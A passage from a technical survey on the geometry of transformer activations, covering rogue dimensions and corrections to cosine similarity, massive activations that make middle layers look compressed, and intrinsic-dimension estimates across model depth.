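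Timkey and van Schijndel tested corrections against human judgements rather than by average cosine, which a method could lower by destroying information. The judgements came from four standard datasets (RG65, WS353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500), which give word pairs similarity ratings averaged over several people. For each of 1,894 words, the researchers averaged the model's activations over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. They then computed the similarity of 4,577 word pairs and correlated it with the ratings, both for the original vectors and after each of four corrections.

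| Correction | What it does | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | Subtracts the mean, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation | Early layers of BERT |
| Centring alone | Subtracts the mean | Final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Top-component removal | Subtracts the mean, then deletes the seven principal components with the most variance | Final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 |
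| Rank correlation | Replaces each value by its rank within the vector | Helped in every layer, but often by less than standardisation or top-component removal |

Standardisation was the most reliable correction. Centring produced large gains in most layers, which suggests that the nonzero mean causes much of the distortion there. Centring failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet because the rogue dimensions in those layers also have exceptionally high variance. Subtracting the mean lowered the average cosine similarity, but one to three dimensions still determined which pairs of vectors were similar.

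Mu and Viswanath proposed top-component removal in 2018 for fixed word vectors, and suggested deleting about one component for every hundred coordinates. The number deleted matters a great deal. In RoBERTa's final layer, deleting one component worked better than deleting seven, so some of the other six presumably carried meaning. In GPT-2's final layer, deleting components did not significantly improve the match with human judgements, however many were deleted.

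One coordinate can add at most about $3/d$ to the rank correlation between two vectors of $d$ coordinates, or 0.004 when $d$ is 768. Rank correlation also requires no statistics from a larger sample of text. However, a rogue dimension has the highest or lowest rank in nearly every vector, and any other coordinate with an unusual mean keeps a similar rank across tokens, so rank correlation removes only part of the shared offset.

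These corrections changed two published conclusions. Earlier work had found that similarities in the final layers hardly correlated with human ratings, and researchers concluded that late layers lose word meaning as they specialise in prediction. After standardisation, the late layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, and sometimes better. Raw cosines had also made two uses of the same word in late layers of GPT-2 and XLNet look no more alike than two random words, as if context had replaced the word's identity. After removing five coordinates, uses of the same word were consistently more alike than random words in every layer.

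The evaluation averaged over hundreds of sentences, so it shows that group means preserve word meaning, but not that standardisation corrects the cosine similarity between two individual tokens.

Parupudi tested top-component removal more recently, on sentence vectors from a wider range of models. On the nine encoders with concentrated variance, removing the top direction raised cosine's rank correlation with human labels from 0.324 to 0.364, and removing the top ten raised it to 0.417. Removing ten random directions instead barely narrowed the gap between cosine and the best alternative measure, from 0.055 to 0.049, so the gain does not come merely from having fewer dimensions. On the ten encoders with well-spread variance, removing the top ten directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, because those directions carried useful information.

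The two studies have conflicting results for GPT-2. Parupudi found that removing top components improved cosine on every concentrated encoder, including GPT-2, where the best alternative's advantage over cosine fell from 0.148 to 0.016. The results may differ because one study averaged the tokens of a sentence and the other averaged one word over many sentences, but neither tested this. Removing components may not work on a new layer, so it is worth checking against an external measure such as human ratings.

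### What standardisation misses

Standardisation handles each coordinate separately. It therefore works only if the dominant direction lies along a coordinate. Consider four points in two dimensions, where the first coordinate is a nuisance and the second carries meaning:

$$A = (10, 1), \quad B = (10, -1), \quad C = (-10, 1), \quad D = (-10, -1)$$

The cosine of $A$ and $B$ is 0.98, although they differ in meaning. The standard deviations are 10 and 1, so standardisation turns the points into $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The cosine of $A$ and $B$ is now 0, and the two coordinates count equally.

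If we rotate the points by 45 degrees, they become, apart from a common factor of $1/\sqrt{2}$,

$$A = (9, 11), \quad B = (11, 9), \quad C = (-11, -9), \quad D = (-9, -11)$$

The cosine of $A$ and $B$ is still 0.98, because rotation preserves cosines. But both coordinates now have the same standard deviation, so standardisation divides them by the same number and leaves the cosines unchanged. The nuisance direction still dominates, but it shows up only as a correlation of 0.98 between the two coordinates, which whitening would correct and standardisation does not. Top-component removal gives the same result before and after the rotation, because it removes the direction of greatest variance whatever its orientation. This leaves $A$ and $C$ identical and $A$ and $B$ opposite.

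Real models have dominant directions that coincide with coordinates, and normalisation is one likely reason. Layer normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant, both specific to that coordinate. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) traced the outlier dimensions of BERT-style models to unusually large factors and constants at the same position in many layers.

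Dominant directions do not always align with single coordinates, however. Parupudi's figures for Mistral-7B imply that its sentence vectors effectively use only about 16 directions. The top principal direction must then hold between 6 and 25 per cent of the variance, but the most variable coordinate holds only 3.2 per cent. At least one dominant direction must therefore be spread over several coordinates, so standardisation can only partly remove it. Checking only the most variable coordinate would also miss some of the concentration.

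Standardisation also works poorly when a coordinate is extreme only for rare tokens. If a coordinate is enormous on one token in 128 and nearly constant on the rest, standardisation places that token 11 standard deviations from the mean and shrinks the differences among the other 127 to almost nothing. The coordinate still dominates some comparisons, but any information it held about ordinary tokens is effectively lost. Standardisation can also inflate a coordinate that hardly varies, giving it the same weight as every other coordinate even if its variation is only noise.

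### Llama, Qwen and Gemma

No published study appears to have repeated the full decomposition, over random token pairs and at every layer, on Llama, Qwen or Gemma models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found average cosines above 0.85 at mid-depth in every model it tested, across five families, and of 0.99 or more in some layers of Qwen3 and OPT. Averages that high could come from one coordinate or from an offset spread over hundreds, so repeating the decomposition seems worthwhile.

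The closest modern equivalent concerns concept vectors. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) built negation vectors for English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese by averaging the difference in activations between negated sentences, such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight", and their positive versions. They measured how similar the four vectors were before and after setting the largest coordinate to zero.

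| Model | Top coordinate's share of squared length | Average cosine between languages, raw | With top coordinate set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.2–52.7% | 0.540 | 0.642 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 85.5–92.6% | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.9–93.2% | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.1–3.8% | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0–1.3% | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1–1.9% | 0.658 | 0.657 |

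Measured by raw cosine, the negation vectors for the four languages are almost identical in the two larger Gemma models and much less similar in Qwen and Llama. With one coordinate set to zero, the cosines for all six models lie between 0.64 and 0.68, so the difference between families disappears. These cosines are still far higher than expected by chance, so the finding that the languages share a negation direction still holds.

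A simple formula reproduces the inflation. If one coordinate holds a share $s$ of the squared length of both vectors, with the same sign in each, and the cosine on the remaining coordinates is $c$, the full cosine is $s + (1-s)c$. For Gemma-3-4B, $s = 0.89$ and $c = 0.643$ give 0.96, the value that Nguyen and colleagues measured. In Gemma-3-1B, the rogue dimension hid similarity instead of exaggerating it, because the coordinate was large in some languages and negligible in others. Two vectors with shares of 0.2 and 52.7 per cent and a cosine of 0.642 on the remaining coordinates could have a full cosine of at most 0.47.

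A difference of means cancels the shared offset but does not remove the effect of a rogue dimension. In the negation vectors from the larger Gemma models, the rogue coordinate is more than 2,000 times the size of the median coordinate. When a coordinate takes such large values, even a small relative difference between negative and positive sentences is enough to dominate the result.

The near-zero effect in Qwen and Llama applies to one layer and token position per model, which Nguyen and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. Other layers or versions may behave differently. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that the largest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, while those in Llama-3-8B rise gradually to 30 or 40. In models with very large middle-layer activations, one or two principal components accounted for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in those layers,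 whereas it took hundreds in models with gradual growth. In Parupudi's sentence vectors, the most variable coordinate accounts for 15 per cent of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 41 per cent in GPT-2.

The effect of standardisation also depends on what is measured. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) measured how part of speech shapes final-layer activations, with and without standardisation. In Pythia 1.4B, standardisation barely changed one component, the interaction between individual words and their part of speech (0.238 without, 0.242 with), but it reduced a measure of overlap between words and classes to about a quarter, from 0.0234 to 0.0055. In three BabyLM models trained on less data, neither measure changed much.

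### Whether rogue dimensions are noise

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether rogue dimensions could be deleted without affecting a model's predictions. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had almost no effect. In BERT, zeroing a rogue dimension often changed predictions more than zeroing an ordinary coordinate did, but much less than its contribution to cosine similarity would suggest.

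A huge coordinate can be harmless at the output if all the unembedding vectors have nearly the same value on it. It then adds nearly the same amount to every token's score, which barely changes the probabilities. This may happen in XLNet, although the experiment does not show it.

Kovaleva and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Disabling two outlier dimensions in BERT-base raised its prediction loss, where lower is better, from 2.30 to 4.53, compared with 2.31 after disabling two random coordinates. Disabling outlier dimensions also raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85 in RoBERTa and from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet. In GPT-2, disabling one coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six together made its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, more than 300 times higher.

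The experiments differ mainly in how much of the network they altered. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the coordinates in all layers at once. Disabling them only in BERT's last layer hardly affected the model, and the damage grew as earlier layers were included. A coordinate can thus be essential in the middle of a network and matter little by the end. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency*, found that different coordinates matter at different depths. In BERT-base, coordinate 381 matters in layers 4 to 6 and coordinate 308 in layers 10 and 11. They also link these coordinates to how often a token occurred in the training data. The studies use different criteria to select coordinates, so their findings may not always concern the same ones.

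Fine-tuned models can store the answer to a task in one of these coordinates. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, trained eight models on five yes-or-no language tasks, then tried to do each task by applying a single threshold to the highest-variance coordinate. In GPT-2, average accuracy fell from 81.9 to 79.7 per cent. With the same method, BERT lost 16 per cent of its accuracy and RoBERTa lost 19 per cent. The same outlier dimensions existed before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may have moved the task information into them. Even so, deleting the top coordinate of the fine-tuned GPT-2 would remove a value that predicts the answer almost as accurately as the full model does.

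*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for recent models. It searches the last layer of eight models for coordinates that take extreme values on at least half of all inputs, unlike massive activations, which occur on a few special tokens. Each model had between 4 and 38 such coordinates. Setting them to zero lowered next-word accuracy from 49.2 to 41.8 per cent in Llama-3-8B and from 49.9 to 32.2 per cent in Qwen-14B, but the loss was tiny in Gemma-9B (48.4 to 48.0) and OPT-13B (42.7 to 42.5). Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

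In most of these models, the outlier dimensions raise the scores of very common words. Without them, Llama-3-8B predicted 12,030 distinct tokens across the test set instead of 8,034. With only the outlier dimensions left, it predicted 150, mainly tokens like "in", "and" and the comma. Macocco and colleagues also found that when Pythia-12B predicted a rarer word such as "States", the outlier dimensions still favoured "the" just as strongly, but the other dimensions outweighed them. The outlier dimensions therefore behave like a constant bias towards frequent words, which context has to overcome.

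A coordinate can be important to the model and still mislead a researcher who compares meanings. A constant preference for frequent words affects every prediction, but it is the same in every activation, so centring removes it without losing information about how activations differ. The part that varies is harder to judge because, in these models, the values of many outlier dimensions correlate with the frequency of the word the model is about to predict. Two activations may then have high cosine similarity because both precede a common word. This similarity reflects something real about the model but is weak evidence that the activations represent the same concept.

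Gemma seems to be an exception in both lines of work. Macocco and colleagues found only a small loss. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the rogue dimension from their negation vectors and used the result to add or remove negation in translations, success rates changed by less than one percentage point on average. However, they also rescaled the shortened vectors to their original length, which made the remaining coordinates about three times larger in the two bigger models. The test therefore shows that the other coordinates are enough to control negation, but not that the rogue dimension has no effect.

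These findings favour standardisation over deletion as a first correction, because standardisation keeps the coordinate but reduces its weight. If a cluster disappears once the coordinate has the same variance as the others, the cluster depended on that coordinate's original scale. A researcher would then need separate evidence, such as an intervention on the model, to argue that the coordinate represents the concept and not word frequency or punctuation.

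## Massive activations and the apparent compression of middle layers

Unlike a rogue dimension, which affects most tokens, massive activations affect only a few, usually including the first token of a text. They can make those tokens' vectors hundreds of times longer than the rest, so a single one can dominate any statistic computed over all the tokens of a text. As a result, the vectors in the middle layers of many models appear to lie almost along a single direction, even where the other tokens' vectors vary along many directions.

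### Enormous values on a few tokens

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) discovered and named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. "Activation" here means a single number, not a whole vector. At a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the median magnitude was 0.2 and the largest was 2,622. At most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers they inspected at once were this extreme, all on two coordinates of two tokens, the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token had massive activations, while in Mixtral-8x7B some words like "and" and "of" had them too. Loosely, a massive activation has a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

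Sun, Chen and colleagues also looked for coordinates with large values on many tokens. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these carried massive activations. The two phenomena can overlap in other models. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-235B, coordinate 1423 exceeds 1,000 on the first token and is also unusually large on most other tokens. Qwen3-Next has a coordinate that stands out on nearly all tokens, but its largest value anywhere is 38.5, so it has no massive activations.

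*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward networks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) write the huge values into the residual stream. Later layers add little to those coordinates, so the values persist until the last few layers cancel them with equally large values of opposite sign. The first token is prone to massive activations because it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map pushes the token towards the direction that the feed-forward network amplifies. In all seven models tested, at least 98 per cent of vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first.

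In Llama 2 7B, hidden states with massive activations have cosine similarities close to 1 with one another, whatever words they represent. A clustering algorithm would put them in a tight group that reflects position and punctuation rather than meaning.

### How one long vector makes a layer look one-dimensional

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a single long vector is enough to make a layer look compressed. Stack the activations of all tokens in a text into a matrix $X$, with one row per token. Its squared singular values $\sigma_1^2 \ge \sigma_2^2 \ge \dots$ divide the total squared length of the rows among perpendicular directions. The share of direction $j$ is $p_j = \sigma_j^2 / \sum_k \sigma_k^2$, and the matrix entropy is

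$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The entropy is 0 if all rows lie along one line and $\log r$ if they are spread equally over $r$ directions. With logarithms to base 2, $2^H$ is the effective number of directions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not centre the rows first, so the top share $p_1$ is not a share of variance.

Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector $x_0$, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\alpha$ be the average squared cosine between $x_0$ and the other vectors, weighted by their squared lengths. The theorem states that

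$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

The proof uses the definition of $\sigma_1^2$ as the largest total squared length that the rows can have along any single direction. It is therefore at least their total along $x_0$, to which the first token contributes $M$ and the others contribute $\alpha R$. Dividing by $M + R$ shows that the top share is at least $(M + \alpha R)/(M + R)$, and a high top share forces the entropy to be low.

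Suppose a text has 99 tokens of length 1 and a first token of length 1,000, all at right angles to one another. Then $M$ is 1,000,000, $R$ is 99, and the top direction holds 99.99 per cent of the squared length. The entropy is about 0.0021 bits, or 1.001 effective directions. Without the first token, the squared length is spread equally over 99 directions, and the entropy is 6.6 bits. If those 99 tokens were all identical, the entropy with the first token included would be 0.0015 bits. With the first token included, the entropy is therefore almost the same whether the other tokens are as varied as possible or identical.

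Centring does not solve this and can create a new problem. In the example, the first token moves the mean by 10 in its own direction. Subtracting that mean gives each ordinary token the same component of −10, so two ordinary tokens that were at right angles now have a cosine of 0.99. In general, if the first token is $L$ times as long as the others and the text has $T$ tokens, centring raises the cosine between unrelated tokens from 0 to about $k^2/(1+k^2)$, where $k = L/T$. If the text in the example had 4,000 tokens, the cosine would be only 0.06. Leaving the long tokens out when computing the mean avoids this problem.

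Averaging all the tokens of a text into one vector has a similar effect. If every text began with the same vector of length 1,000 and its other vectors had length 1, the averages for any two texts of 100 tokens would have a cosine of at least 0.98. A difference of means may not fully cancel the shared component, because massive activations vary somewhat between texts. The largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

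### Evidence from measurements and ablations

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the length of the first token's vector and the entropy at every layer of six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using 7,500 mathematics problems. When the vector suddenly lengthened, the entropy fell. Layer-to-layer changes in the two had an average correlation of −0.9 across models, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Llama-3-8B was an outlier because its first token's vector is already very long at almost every layer, so there is little change to correlate. Three more models, with 70 to 120 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, but on a single prompt.

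Both quantities change abruptly at one or two layers, so a few points largely determine each correlation. The theorem provides a stronger test. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, its upper bound on entropy almost equals the measured entropy, so the first token alone can account for nearly all of the drop in entropy.

They also removed the massive activation from Llama-3-8B by deleting what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention regardless of content, also disappeared. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations develop in more than one stage, and the compression disappeared completely only when the researchers ablated every stage.

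The paper's text gives these entropies in bits, but its plots label them as normalised (divided by the maximum). An entropy of 0.5 bits would correspond to only 1.4 effective directions, so the layer would still be almost one-dimensional. Half the maximum would correspond to about 10 directions for a text of 100 tokens. The normalised reading seems more likely, given how much ordinary tokens vary in a closely related Llama model.

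An ablation also changes what the rest of the network computes. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, perplexity rose from 5.47 to infinity, so the entropy of later layers after such an ablation is that of a damaged model. A better way to find out how ordinary tokens vary is to run the model unchanged and exclude the high-norm tokens from the measurement.

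### What happens without the first token

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, computed the top direction's share of variance, which involves centring, at the middle layer of several models, first for all tokens and then after excluding some. The table gives results for passages of up to 128 tokens. For two of the models that add a special start token before the text, they also ran a version without it.

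| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Without special tokens too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start token | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the apparent compression comes almost entirely from the first token. With all tokens included, Llama's participation ratio (its effective number of directions) is about 1.07, and almost any cosine would look unremarkable against the chance baseline. Without the first token, the participation ratio is at least 35, because it can't be lower than one divided by the top share, and the spread of chance cosines is at most about 0.17. The very high baselines that Reblitz-Richardson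 calculated for Llama and Qwen could have the same cause, if the samples included such tokens.

Dropping the first position does not work for every model. It barely changes the result for Pythia-1.4B, Qwen-2.5-7B, or Llama without its start token, probably because later tokens also have massive activations. In Gemma-2-2B, the start token is responsible, but with passages of up to 512 tokens, excluding position zero left the share unchanged at 70.8 per cent, while excluding special tokens reduced it to 11.8 per cent. This suggests that padding added to short passages occupied position zero and the start token came later.

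Filtering activations by length avoids these problems, but the cutoff has to suit the layer. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed activations more than 5, 10 or 20 times the median length. At layer 7, each cutoff removed the same 0.8 per cent of tokens and lowered the top share from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent. At layer 30, the cutoff of 20 removed nothing and left the top share at 75 per cent, while the cutoffs of 5 and 10 lowered it to about 8 per cent.

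The distortion from centring also seems to occur in practice. Delisle and Tan's reconstruction errors for GPT-2 imply that about 30 per cent of ordinary-length tokens' squared distance from the mean lies along the top direction. When the researchers dropped the first token and recomputed the mean, no direction accounted for more than 3.9 per cent of the variance.

Massive activations also inflate the scores that researchers use to judge SAEs. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B reconstructed 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the top direction. Almost any feature that distinguishes ordinary tokens would have to lie outside that direction.

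### Interpreting the compression as computation

Several papers treat low entropy in the middle layers as part of how a model processes information. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose three phases, in which a model mixes information between tokens, compresses it and then refines it for prediction. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) describes near-zero entropy as a collapse of token representations into a low-rank subspace, although the 99-token example has near-zero entropy without such a collapse.

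*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) studied 14 models answering multiple-choice questions. At each layer, Eliasof centred a prompt's activations and calculated the effective number of directions in which they vary, using the entropy of the variances along those directions. This number fell to a minimum inside the network and then rose, which Eliasof interprets as the model compressing the prompt before comparing the answers. For at least one model, the timing suggests a simpler explanation, that massive activations lower the number. The minimum in Qwen2.5-7B lies at a relative depth of about 0.11, or the fourth of 28 layers, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that massive activations arise in the feed-forward networks of this model's fourth and fifth layers.

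The minimum also hardly moved when Eliasof reworded prompts or replaced the answers with placeholders, and it was absent before training. A nearly constant vector on the first token, learned in training, would produce all of these results. Other tokens still carry specific information at this depth. When Eliasof copied the activations of one replacement answer into the original prompt, that answer became the model's top choice in about one example in ten.

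If entropy mainly reflects one token, it need not predict how well a layer represents meaning, and the evidence on this is mixed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that simple classifiers and text-embedding tasks gave the best results 25 to 75 per cent of the way through the model, where compression is strongest. But *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that semantic performance was weak near the entropy minimum, where shared wording had its greatest influence, and that meaning separated cleanly only in later layers.

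Some changes with depth do not come from special tokens. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) corrects its first version, which had counted the tokens that mark the beginning or end of a sequence. Excluding them raised the effective dimension, but it still rose and then fell across layers. Intrinsic dimension, which depends on distances between nearby points, can rise in layers where matrix entropy falls.

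### Fixed bias or useful structure

Massive activations behave much like constants. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to their average values, LLaMA2-7B's perplexity stayed at 5.47. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along the top direction with the average for its position, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction loss stayed at 2.600, but using one average for all positions raised it to 4.610. In Qwen-2.5-7B, even position averages raised the loss from 2.578 to 4.437, so position does not determine the value in that model.

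Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that massive activations result from design choices and are not needed for good performance. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. Adding a normalisation step after each block reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8. Another variant reduced the largest value to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0.

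Qiu and colleagues argue that the outliers have a function. Normalisation divides a vector by its length, so one huge coordinate shrinks all the others, which lets a model control their scale. When they capped values at 1,000 during training, the final loss rose from 1.964 to 1.970, and with a cap of 100 or less training failed. When they instead added learned gates that could do the rescaling directly, the largest value fell from 6,000 to 430 and the loss improved to 1.951. This largely reconciles the two positions, since models may need the rescaling but not the extreme values.

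Other evidence suggests that training tends to recreate massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their predictions, and the outlier reappeared inside that channel. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations and resistance to adversarial changes in the input increase together during training. This is a correlation, though they also offer a theoretical account of it.

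Two papers try to put these findings to use. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, masked some of the coordinates of the attention input that normalisation amplifies most. This weakened attention sinks but did not eliminate them. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, accuracy on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, rose from 53.8 to 54.3 per cent. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, steered a model towards a subject by changing only the coordinates with the largest average values. In 34 of the 57 MMLU subjects, this was more accurate than changing all coordinates, but that margin could easily be chance.

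Roh and colleagues' examples also show that a coordinate can be uninformative on one token and informative on others. On a biology question, coordinate 334 of Gemma-2-2B has a value of 2,048 on the start token and 324 on the opening word, "The". Its next-highest values, 130 to 150, are on words like "biology" and "Krebs". Deleting the coordinate would discard the information in these smaller values, so for comparing meanings it is safer to exclude the extreme tokens from the analysis and leave the model unchanged.

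## The mid-depth peak in intrinsic dimension

Massive activations can make a middle layer look almost one-dimensional, but estimates based on the distances between neighbouring points often show that the middle layers have the highest dimension in the network. Many reported clusters come from these layers. The evidence is mostly against explaining them by the change in dimension instead of by meaning. A higher dimension should make accidental clusters rarer, and in several studies the clearest clusters appear after the peak.

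### Measuring dimension from neighbour distances

Intrinsic dimension (ID) is the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally. A sheet of paper has an ID of 2 even when it is crumpled into a ball. Principal component analysis would give the ball a dimension of 3, because it measures how far the whole set extends in each direction.

The TwoNN estimator needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose the points near a given point have constant density in $d$ dimensions, so that the number within a radius $r$ grows as $r^d$. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$, and the probability that it lies within $r_2/x$ of the centre is $x^{-d}$. The ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ therefore has a Pareto distribution:

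$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad x \ge 1$$

The logarithm of $\mu$ has mean $1/d$, so the estimate from $n$ points is the inverse of the mean log ratio:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \mu_i}$$

If the mean log ratio is 0.05, the estimated intrinsic dimension is 20, and the second neighbour is typically only about 5 per cent farther away than the first. In two dimensions, the mean log ratio would be 0.5, and the second neighbour would typically be about 65 per cent farther away than the first.

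Two neighbours cover a very small region, where noise can hide the shape of the data. Noise spreads points in every direction, so at short distances a thin sheet looks thicker than it is. At long distances, curvature and uneven density cause errors instead. GRIDE, a generalisation of TwoNN, lets researchers vary the neighbourhood size by comparing the distances to the $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours. Let $u = (r_k/r_{2k})^d$, the share of the larger ball's volume that lies inside the smaller one. At constant density, $u$ has the same distribution as the median of $2k-1$ random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1:

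$$p(u) = \frac{[u(1-u)]^{k-1}}{B(k,k)}$$

Here $B$ is the beta function, and the estimate is the $d$ that makes the observed distances most likely. Setting $k = 1$ gives TwoNN. Researchers compute the estimate for several values of $k$ and look for a range where it hardly changes.

Noise may be a minor problem in practice. When *Less is More* (2025) added small random perturbations to last-layer vectors from RoBERTa, local estimates based on TwoNN remained stable. Bias is more serious. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that TwoNN and a related estimator underestimate the true dimension by more as it grows, so an estimate of 20 could come from data with a much higher dimension.

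### Where the peak appears

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues found the pattern in transformers trained on proteins and images. They averaged the vectors for each protein or image and applied TwoNN to the averages. In ESM-2, a family of protein models, ID rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the network, with higher peaks in larger models. It then fell to between 5 and 7 for most of the remaining layers. In iGPT, which predicts images pixel by pixel, ID peaked at between 25 and 32, then dipped to about 22. The two larger iGPT models then had a shallow second peak. A brief test on the language model Llama-2-70B gave a profile with three peaks.

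In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) were the first to study intrinsic dimension in language models in detail. They tested OPT, Llama-3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, each with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and activations of width 4,096. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and divided each set into samples of 10,000. Each sequence contributed one point per layer, the activation of its last token, which is the only token whose activation can depend on the whole sequence.

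The estimated IDs were in the tens, about a hundredth of the width. In four of the models, ID rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT, ID was high from about layer 17 to 23. All five models had a second peak near the end, but only OLMo's was as high as its first. Cheng and colleagues chose the GRIDE neighbourhood separately for each model and text collection, usually around $k = 32$, and found that doubling or halving it barely changed the profiles.

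As a control, they also shuffled the order of the tokens in each collection, and ID stayed low at every layer. Across checkpoints from Pythia's training, ID increased at every layer and the peak became more pronounced. The peak therefore depends on both training and coherent input, not just on the transformer design.

Later studies varied the models, the estimators and the texts. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) used multiple-choice questions. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used longer passages and newer models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) included every token of each passage.

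| Study | Models | Each point is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 5 models, 6.5–8 billion parameters | Last token of a 20-token sequence | Peak in the tens, mostly between layers 7 and 20 |
| Joshi and colleagues | 28 models | Last token of a multiple-choice prompt | Values from about 5 to 37; clear hump only in feed-forward outputs |
| Baroni and colleagues | 6 models, 7–14 billion parameters | Last token of a 100-word passage | Mid-depth peak in all six; late second peak in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen |
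| Mabrok | 6 models, 124 million–1.5 billion parameters | Any token; about 1,800 per layer | TwoNN peak of 19.2 to 22.1 |
| Schulte and Rügamer | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B | Last token of one of 10,000 prompts | Rise mainly in the early layers |

Mabrok's peaks hardly vary across models whose widths range from 768 to 2,048. Joshi and colleagues report a partial exception. They found a clear peak in what the feed-forward networks add to the residual stream, but ID in the residual stream changed more smoothly and often in one direction. One possible reason is that the prompts for each task follow a template, so they end similarly, while random passages end in many different words. Whatever the reason, the profile depends on the texts as well as the model.

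### How a layer can be compressed and high-dimensional at once

Matrix entropy falls almost to zero in the middle layers of many models, where intrinsic dimension is near its maximum. These results are compatible because the two quantities measure different properties of different sets of points.

Entropy and the share of variance are linear, global measures, so a few very long vectors can determine them. ID is local, and each point contributes one ratio regardless of its vector's length. Suppose the data have 19 independent coordinates with variance 1 and a twentieth with variance 10,000. The large coordinate accounts for 99.8 per cent of the variance, and the participation ratio, the effective number of linear directions, is 1.004. But the ID is 20, because points that are close on the large coordinate still differ on the other 19.

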